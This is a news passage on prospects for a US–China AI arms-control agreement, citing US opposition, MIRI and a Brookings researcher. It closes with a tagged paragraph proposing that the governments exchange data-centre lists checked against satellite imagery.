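The United States is also an obstacle. Trump has said it opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. One Democratic member of Congress called in November for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, but she doesn't speak for the government that would have to sign. MIRI says the political will for its agreement doesn't exist yet. Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, but Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

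A more modest step would be for the two governments to exchange lists of large data centres without limiting what anyone does in them. Each government could check the other's list against its own satellite images for sites above about 10,000 chips, and neither would have to let anyone in. If a list left out a site visible in the images, the other government would learn something about how reliable its rival's declarations were, at very little risk to itself.
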